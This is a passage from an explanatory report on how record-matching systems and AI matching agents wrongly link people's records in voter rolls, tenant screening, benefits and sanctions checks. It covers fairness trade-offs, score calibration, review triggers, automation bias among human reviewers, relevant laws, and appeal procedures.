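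Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked for calibrated scores in both groups, the same average score for true cases in both, and the same average score for false cases in both. The core of the argument is short. Call the average for true cases y and the average for false cases x. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so b = b × y + (1 − b) × x, which rearranges to

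x ÷ (1 − y) = b ÷ (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, and applies it to COMPAS: keep the score calibrated and equalise error rates only in the decision made from it. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decision, so when base rates differ, a "yes" remains less reliable for one group. In the table above, removals would be wrong 15 or 21 percent of the time in group B, compared with 5 percent in group A.

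Matching has an advantage over predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because the correct answer already exists when the decision is made. A fingerprint or an ID number can show almost conclusively whether two records belong to one person. If such evidence gave a precision of 99.9 percent in both groups, with 2 percent of true matches missed in each, the false match rates in the example would be 0.10 and 0.03 percent. The rates would still be unequal, but the gap would affect very few people.

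### Aligning the scores

An office could adjust one group's scores to resemble the other's instead of moving the threshold. Moslemi and Milani propose two methods, Calib and C-Calib, that work on the output of any matcher.

Calib replaces each pair's score with an average of the scores at the same rank in each group, weighted by group size. In the paper's example, a majority pair scores 0.34, about two thirds of the way down the majority's list. The scores at that rank are 0.31 in the majority list and 0.46 in the minority list. Minority pairs make up 40 percent of the data, so the new score is 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.37. After this adjustment, any threshold accepts about the same share of pairs from each group.

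Calib gives both groups the same distribution of scores, which is the wrong goal when one group has a larger share of true matches. Suppose a perfect matcher scores every true match 1 and every other pair 0. Group A has 6 true matches among 100 pairs, and group B has 50 among 100. Calib would change the scores in each group to 1 for the top 6 pairs, 0.5 for the next 44 and 0 for the rest. A threshold above 0.5 would then miss 44 of B's true matches, while a threshold below 0.5 would accept 44 false matches in A.

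C-Calib avoids this by first sorting pairs into probable matches and probable non-matches, then averaging only within each set. It would leave the perfect matcher unchanged. In a test on product listings, the gaps between groups in the two error rates, added together and averaged over all thresholds, came to 19.5 percentage points. Calib widened this total to 30.9, while C-Calib narrowed it to 7.4. Neither method reduced the matchers' ranking accuracy by much more than one point.

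C-Calib's results are good, but they come from tests on products, restaurants, music and academic papers, and the only personal characteristic tested was whether a paper had an author with a female first name. C-Calib also relies on guessing which pairs match, and it would guess worst on people who share a name. Results also depend on the reference data. When Moslemi and Milani ran Calib on a music dataset with the matchers' training data as the reference, the gap between groups in the share of pairs accepted barely changed for one matcher and grew from 10.8 to 13.9 points for another.

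An aligned score is no longer a probability, despite the methods' names. The pair's score moved from 0.34 to 0.37 without any new evidence, so the cost rule can't use the new number. Both methods also require a group label for each pair.

### Better evidence instead of a different bar

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while new evidence can reduce both. In group B's 0.75 band, 150 pairs belong to the same person and 50 don't. Lowering the threshold to include this band links all 200. If the office instead checks the last four Social Security digits, and clerks have recorded them correctly in 95 percent of the true pairs, it will link about 142 of the 150 true pairs and almost certainly none of the other 50.

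Some election offices could get these digits without asking voters. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reports that several states have copied missing numbers from driver's licence files, and it expects this to improve matching within and between states. Utah found that 2.9 percent of its 2,069,640 voter records lacked a licence number, a Social Security number or both, and it added or updated numbers in about 43,000 records.

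Adding identifiers doesn't correct an outdated citizenship field or help people who have no number on file. An office that relies on these numbers should check which groups lack them.

### Should race or ethnicity set the threshold?

US law makes a threshold based on race hard to defend. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored rule. The National Voter Registration Act requires states to maintain their rolls in a uniform and nondiscriminatory way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid lenders and landlords to treat applicants differently because of race or national origin. An office that lowered the threshold for group B to equalise error rates would remove B's voters on weaker evidence than A's. Raising B's threshold would be meant to protect B's voters, but it would still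 classify people by race, and a court would probably ask why the office had not calibrated its scores first.

Using the same threshold for every group can also carry legal risk. In 2015 the US Supreme Court confirmed that housing rules can be illegal because of their effects, even without an intent to discriminate. A landlord could be sued on that basis if its matching software wrongly rejects many more applicants from one group.

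The moral case for setting thresholds by race is that voters don't choose to have many namesakes or careless clerks, and an office that knows its system fails one group more often isn't excused by ignoring race. But separate thresholds would treat two voters with identical evidence differently. The office would also have to classify every voter by race, and surname-based estimates labelled only about half of Florida's Black voters correctly. When two records came from different groups, the office would have to decide which group's threshold applies.

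The objection to using race to set the threshold seems stronger than the case for it, as long as the office measures errors by race and fixes their causes. The harm an error would do is a better reason for different thresholds. Losing a food card hurts a family with no savings more than one with savings, and an office can require stronger evidence before cancelling that family's card without asking about anyone's ethnicity.

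### Can name frequency do the work?

For false matches caused by shared names, adjusting for name frequency works better than adjusting for ethnicity. In the surname table, the uncorrected scores needed for Smith and Garcia are only one point apart, while those for Garcia and a surname with 100 bearers are 13.5 points apart. A separate threshold for Hispanic voters would treat a Garcia the same as a Hispanic voter with a very rare surname, and it would not help voters named Smith.

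When two records share the name Maria Garcia, weighting the match by surname frequency alone still overstates the evidence that they belong to the same person. Weighting by the frequency of the full name corrects most of this error without an ethnicity field.

Adjusting for name frequency helps much less with missed matches. In the most unequal North Carolina simulation, the adjustment still left Hispanic voters' missed match rate 36 percentage points above White voters'. A name's frequency doesn't show that a clerk dropped María García López's second surname. To account for such errors, a program needs error rates that reflect the form of the name, the script and the source of the record. Name frequency also doesn't help with outdated records, such as those of Wisconsin voters who had moved away and back.

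Some of these features, especially script, are closely tied to national origin, so an office should be able to show that each one makes the probabilities more accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that a person's group adds no information once the other features are known. The office can test this assumption by checking whether pairs with the same calibrated probability are true matches equally often in each group. If pairs rated 0.95 are true matches 95 percent of the time for White voters and 90 percent for Black voters, the program is missing some relevant information, perhaps how often people move.

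## Which cases should a person check, and does checking work?

The landlord's agent has linked Marcus Williams, the 38-year-old bus driver, to the court file of a convicted man nine years older. Before the agent declines his application, a small program outside it could compare the two birth years and send the case to a person because they conflict. This rule is a review trigger, a condition written in advance and checked before any adverse action.

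Ordinary program code should block the "decline" button whenever a trigger applies, though the agent can still ask for help at any time. The design by Papadakis and colleagues instead lets the agent decide when it needs help. That leaves the decision to the system whose judgment is in doubt, and Tao and colleagues found that current agents are poor at knowing when to ask.

### Seven triggers and the evidence for them

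| Trigger | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| No unique identifier agrees | Social Security digits differed in a quarter of Iowa's pairs with the same name and birth date | Strong, from real voters |
| The name is common | About 97 percent of matching vote records from 2012 were coincidences | Strong, from real voters |
| The names are in different scripts, or one is romanised | Language models' errors clustered in these pairs | Good, but mostly about missed matches |
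| A field conflicts | Models misread small date differences that a fixed rule handles correctly | Fair, from synthetic customers |
| The only link runs through a third record | Following chains of matches cut one benchmark's F1 to 0.2 percent | Good for conventional programs, untested for agents |
| The stated reasons contradict the decision | This explained 17 of one model's 24 misses | Weak, from one model in one test |
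| The action is hard to undo | None; it follows from the cost rule | Judgement |

A common name can be measured in two ways. An office can look up how many people have it, or it can count the rivals in its own files. For the count, Lam and colleagues, in their work on clerical review, use the effective number of plausible candidates:

exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is each candidate's probability of being the right person, assuming that one of them is. Three equally likely candidates give a result of 3. If one has a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the result is about 1.1. In the team's test file, most records with a likely match had one clear candidate, but one group averaged five, and 293 records averaged 77.

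In tenant screening, this count can miss a shared name. If the bus driver has no criminal record, the court database may hold only one Marcus Williams, the convicted man, and the count will be 1. The trigger should therefore also use the name's frequency in the population.

Field conflicts need sorting before a person reviews them. A fixed program should compare the dates, because the models in Huyut's sanctions test described the date evidence correctly in only 98.3 to 98.5 percent of alerts. If the dates clearly conflict and no stronger evidence connects the records, the program can reject the match. A person should review less clear cases, such as the two men named Anthony Jones in the RealPage example, whose birth dates differed by exactly a year.

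A program can check whether a model's decision follows from its reasons with almost no effort. In Huyut's test, this check would have caught most of Qwen's misses but none of DeepSeek's or Gemma's, because those two models' decisions did follow from their mistaken reasons.

None of the seven triggers reliably catches a correct link to an outdated record. SAVE's errors justify another trigger for any action that depends on a fact that can change, such as citizenship, an address or ownership of a car.

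Too many triggers would overwhelm the reviewers. If seven triggers each flagged 10 percent of cases independently, together they would flag 52 percent. Real triggers overlap (the bus driver's case sets off at least four), which lowers the total, but an office should still count how many errors each trigger catches that the others miss. It should also compare waiting times across groups, because triggers for common names and romanised names will delay some groups more often.

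### The cases that no trigger catches

If a bank's staff review only the customers its model escalates, they will miss any listed people it wrongly clears. In Huyut's test, Gemma escalated 1,100 listed people and seven innocent customers, and cleared 17 listed people and 1,646 innocent customers. Reviewing every escalation would have found the seven harmless errors but none of the 17 serious ones, so Huyut recommended sampling the cleared alerts.

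The same reasoning applies when a match would help the person. If an agent fails to link a claimant to her pension contributions, no flag appears, and a reviewer who sees only proposed matches will never open her file.

A person who checks only the pairs just below the match threshold can also miss many true matches. Lam and colleagues ran a linkage program on 50,000 records whose true matches were known and divided the candidate pairs into ten bands by estimated match probability. In the sixth-lowest band, the program's estimates averaged 2 percent, but 71 percent of the pairs were true matches. Based on the published counts, about a quarter of all true matches were in the six lowest bands.

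An office can estimate how many true matches an agent has missed by sampling each band separately. Suppose an agent rejects 1,000 pairs close to the threshold and 9,000 far below it. Staff check 300 of the close pairs and find 15 true matches, then check 200 of the distant pairs and find one. The estimated number of missed matches is 1,000 × 15/300 + 9,000 × 1/200 = 50 + 45 = 95, and nearly half of them are far below the threshold. The estimate of 45 is based on a single missed match, so the office should check more distant pairs before relying on it. Sampling also leaves most missed matches uncorrected, because staff can fix only the ones they find in the sample.

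### How good are human reviewers?

Gross and Mueller-Smith used fingerprints to grade the decisions of research assistants, who were told to declare a match only when confident. The assistants still found 92 percent of the true matches among 5,000 pairs, which implies that they missed only about 13.

Thirteen misses are too few to compare groups. Gross and Mueller-Smith instead trained one model on the assistants' answers and another on fingerprint answers for the same number of pairs, then tested both on new records.

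| Group | True matches found: human answers | True matches found: fingerprints | Precision: human answers | Precision: fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81% | 89% | 97% | 94% |
| Black | 81% | 86% | 97% | 96% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Men | 77% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Women | 76% | 86% | 95% | 83% |

Models that learned from the assistants' decisions instead of fingerprints found a smaller share of true matches. The drop was 14 percentage points for Hispanic people, compared with 8 for White people, and 10 for women, compared with 6 for men. This is good evidence that the assistants were too cautious about matching Hispanic people and women, but it is indirect, because the models may have exaggerated or softened the assistants' habits.

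The caution also made matches more accurate for women. The model trained on human answers was wrong in 5 percent of its matches, compared with 17 percent for the one trained on fingerprints. A clerk who approves voter removals should be cautious about confirming a match, but the same caution in a pension office would deny more Hispanic claimants credit for their own contributions.

### Deference to the machine

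Those research assistants worked without a computer's suggestion, but a person who reviews an agent's match usually sees the agent's answer. People tend to rely on such answers even when other evidence contradicts them, which is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

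The most relevant experiments use faces, since checking whether two photographs show the same person resembles checking whether two records match. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two to ten seconds each. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

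The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below what the system scored alone. Participants sometimes overruled its correct answers and accepted its wrong ones. In the 774 decisions where the system was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer of their own 138 times. They did so in 33 percent of cases where they had called their answer a guess and 7 percent where they had been definite.

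These participants were untrained, and the photographs disappeared before they gave either answer. A clerk who can reopen a court file may be better at rejecting a wrong suggestion. Still, the results suggest that having just any person check an accurate system's output won't necessarily make it safer.

Several features of real review work are likely to make deference worse, including the rarity of mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed nearly half the mismatched faces when these made up 10 percent of the pairs, but only a quarter when they made up 50 percent. A more accurate agent leaves its reviewers fewer errors to find, so they may miss a larger share of them.

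Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when masks made the faces harder to compare. Review triggers select hard cases on purpose, so reviewers may rely on the agent most in the cases they are asked to check.

Adding a second reviewer won't necessarily help, because a reviewer who sees the first one's decision is not an independent check. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, told some of their 376 volunteers that an earlier identity decision came from a computer and others that it came from a person. That decision influenced both groups about equally.

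Extra effort can also discourage people from rejecting an AI's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall, but in a benefits office those two mistakes do very different harm. Telangana created the same incentive when it required officials to justify overruling its software but not accepting it.

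Beck and colleagues also found that people caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Similarly, a reviewer may spot a wrong birth year but overlook an outdated citizenship field. In the study, offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference, and people who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts.

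### Making the check more independent

An office could have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but many of Hua and colleagues' participants decided first and still deferred to the AI. The office could go further and record the reviewer's unaided answer as final, or send any disagreement to someone who sees neither answer. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task alone.

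Reviewers should also see a score, if the agent has one. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only "match" or "mismatch", but seeing only the label made them more likely to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs.

An independent check needs independent evidence as well as an independent reviewer. *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026) describes an audit in which one person, with AI assistance, checked 137 pairs of company records. The reviewer reached a verdict on 136 and agreed with the dataset's label every time. But for 107 of the pairs, the evidence came only from a single company registry, so an error there could have made both the label and the verdict wrong. A clerk who checks the Marcus Williams match by reading the news reports that the agent chose will probably reach the agent's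 conclusion, so she needs the court file and the rental application.

Two other measures seem sensible, though they rest on judgement. An office can plant cases with known answers among the real ones, which shows whether reviewers are still catching errors and gives them more errors to practise on. It can also offer reviewers "cannot tell" as an answer and take no adverse action against the person concerned when they choose it. No published study appears to have tested whether a combination of such measures works for people supervising a matching agent.

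### How much work is it?

Huyut's figures show how much the choice of method changes the workload. The table assumes that a bank screens a million customers and each review takes ten minutes.

| Method | Innocent customers sent for review, per 1,000 screened | Review time per million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 135.5 | about 22,600 hours |
| Date rule | 24.4 | about 4,100 hours |
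| DeepSeek | 16.9 | about 2,800 hours |
| Qwen | 7.0 | about 1,200 hours |
| Gemma | 0.6 | about 100 hours |

A real bank would have far fewer customers who resemble listed people than this test did, so its totals would be lower. The comparison still suggests that a bank would have time to check a sample of the alerts its model clears. Checking 3,000 of them at random would take 500 hours, bringing the total with Gemma to 600 hours, about a seventh of what the date rule requires. If the sample contained no listed people, the bank could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared alerts had been cleared wrongly.

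A proper check may take more than ten minutes, but checks in practice are much shorter, too short for a reviewer to order a court file. The clerks who searched the 1987 farm census list for duplicates averaged about 29 seconds per record. Beck and colleagues' participants took 48 seconds per table after the first few. Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control.

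Workload is a weak reason not to check the voters SAVE flags. For every million voters, it flags about 180 people, so even two hours on each would take 360 hours. But under Crosscheck's broad rule, Iowa alone received 100,140 pairs in 2012, and ten minutes on each would have taken almost 17,000 hours. An office with more flags than it can check needs to improve its matching rule before hiring more clerks.

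### Laws that already require a check

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act has required a check for some government matching since 1988. Before a federal benefits agency can stop, reduce or refuse someone's payments because of a covered database match, it must independently verify the information, tell the person what it found and how to contest it, and wait for the response period to end. That period is 30 days unless the programme has its own. If the match concerns income or property, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and when. A similar rule in Telangana would have required officials to establish whether Bee's husband owned the car.

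The act has large gaps. An agency's data integrity board can waive independent verification when the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid, and the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. An agency can also act early to protect public health or safety. The act exempts many statistical, tax and law-enforcement matches. It mainly covers federal benefits and payrolls, so it doesn't restrict a landlord, a bank or a credit agency. It also fits voter registration poorly, because registering to vote isn't a benefit payment.

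Article 76(5) of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. According to Huyut, a bank may use automated or AI-based decisions in its customer checks only if there is "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to make the checks stricter or lighter. The customer can also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

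Huyut points out that if clearing a sanctions alert counts as one of these decisions, a model that sends fewer alerts to people makes more of these decisions without human involvement. The bank may then need someone to review cleared alerts, and it is unclear whether reviewing a sample would be enough.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, the rule might still apply to a company that supplies match scores even if a clerk at its client approves every one.

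The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. People must be able to oversee these systems and, under Article 14, should stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for matching names and birth dates. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

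None of these laws ensures that the review works. A clerk who approves 500 matches an hour might satisfy an inspector who asks only whether a person was involved. An office could offer better evidence by planting errors and reporting how many its reviewers catch.

### Notify, suspend or act first?

The timing of an office's action can matter as much as who checks the match. Suppose an office flags 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and 22 percent of those 200 answer a letter. Wisconsin's postcard caught about the same share of known errors.

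| Order of action | Wrongly flagged people who lose something | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts, then act | None, if the check finds every error | No loss |
| Send a letter, then act on silence | 156 | Until they notice and appeal |
| Suspend, then check | 200 | Until the check ends |
| Act, then correct | 200 | Until they notice and appeal |

Suspending before a person checks makes sense when waiting would defeat the purpose, as when a customer who may be under sanctions could move money abroad within minutes. The check then has to be quick, and the freeze should end automatically if the bank misses its own deadline. A month's suspension of a benefit that buys food may do most of the harm of cancelling it. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which entitled welfare recipients to a hearing before the state stopped their payments. Six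 years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government.

Some offices can avoid the choice. Wisconsin listed voters it suspected had moved in separate poll books, which kept a record of those suspicions and required very little time from voters who hadn't moved.

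Under US credit reporting law, an employer who plans to reject an applicant because of a background report must first give the applicant a copy, but a landlord can refuse an applicant and send notice afterwards. If the report wrongly includes another person's conviction, the applicant can dispute it, but the screening company normally has 30 days to investigate, and by then someone else will probably have rented the apartment. Landlords should also have to provide a copy of the report before refusing an applicant because of it.

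#### Who has to prove it?

A letter that demands proof within 30 days, like the one Texas voters received after SAVE flagged them, puts the burden on the person who knows least about the match. The bus driver can't easily prove that he is not the Marcus Williams in a court file he has never seen, but the screening company can open the file and read the birth date. Once somebody complains, US credit law puts the burden on the credit agency, which must delete or correct disputed information that it can't verify. The office should likewise have to prove, before it takes adverse action, that the records belong to one person and that the damaging fact is still true.

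Asking the person is reasonable when they hold the only evidence. A citizen born abroad, for example, may have a certificate that no database lists. Even then, the office can ask without treating a failure to reply as an answer, since Wisconsin learned almost nothing from people's failure to reply.

Letters also work less well for some people than for others. They go to the address on file, which is often the detail that is out of date, so tenants who move frequently are less likely to receive them. People who read the office's language poorly, work long shifts or fear contact with the authorities may not reply in time. These are plausible expectations, not measured rates. An office could measure the rates by recording, for each group, how many letters came back, how many people replied and how many missed the deadline but later turned out to be right.

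### Logs, reversals and appeals

An office can correct a match only if it can reconstruct how the match was made. For a conventional program, the two records, the score and the threshold may be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that older models of human oversight assume that a person receives a system's output, whereas overseeing an agent requires a record of its actions. For the landlord's agent, that means recording each search, the results it returned, the documents the agent opened and ignored, the candidates it rejected, the triggers that applied, the version of the model, and what the reviewer saw before deciding. The log will contain sensitive facts about strangers who share the applicant's name, so the company should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

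A match is easiest to reverse if the system never overwrites the original records. It can store the match as a separate link with its own date, score and evidence, so that removing the link separates the records again.

Removing the link isn't always enough. Han and colleagues found that one wrong record in a profile made a model more likely to accept another, so staff should recheck everything the agent added after the mistake. They also need to tell anyone who received the merged profile, which the GDPR generally requires when an organisation corrects or erases personal data. The system should record that the two men are different people, or next month's run may join them again. To prevent similar errors from returning, US credit law lets an agency restore deleted information only if its source certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must then tell the consumer.

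Offices should also track how often reviewers and appeals overturn matches, separately for each group. These numbers are easy to misread. For example, an agent could make twice as many mistakes about group B, while fewer of the people affected appeal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong matches | 40 | 80 |
| Share of wrongly matched people who appeal | 50% | 25% |
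| Matches overturned | 20 | 20 |

The overturn rate is 2 percent for both groups, so it shows none of the difference in their error rates. To find that difference, the office has to check a random sample of actions that nobody appealed.

Reviewers may overturn one group's matches more often even when the agent is equally accurate for both groups. If staff reject 15 percent of group B's matches and 5 percent of group A's, the agent may be making more mistakes about B, or the staff may be too reluctant to confirm B's matches, as Gross and Mueller-Smith's assistants were with Hispanic people. The office can find out whether to fix the agent or retrain the reviewers by planting cases with known answers, in equal numbers and of equal difficulty for both groups.
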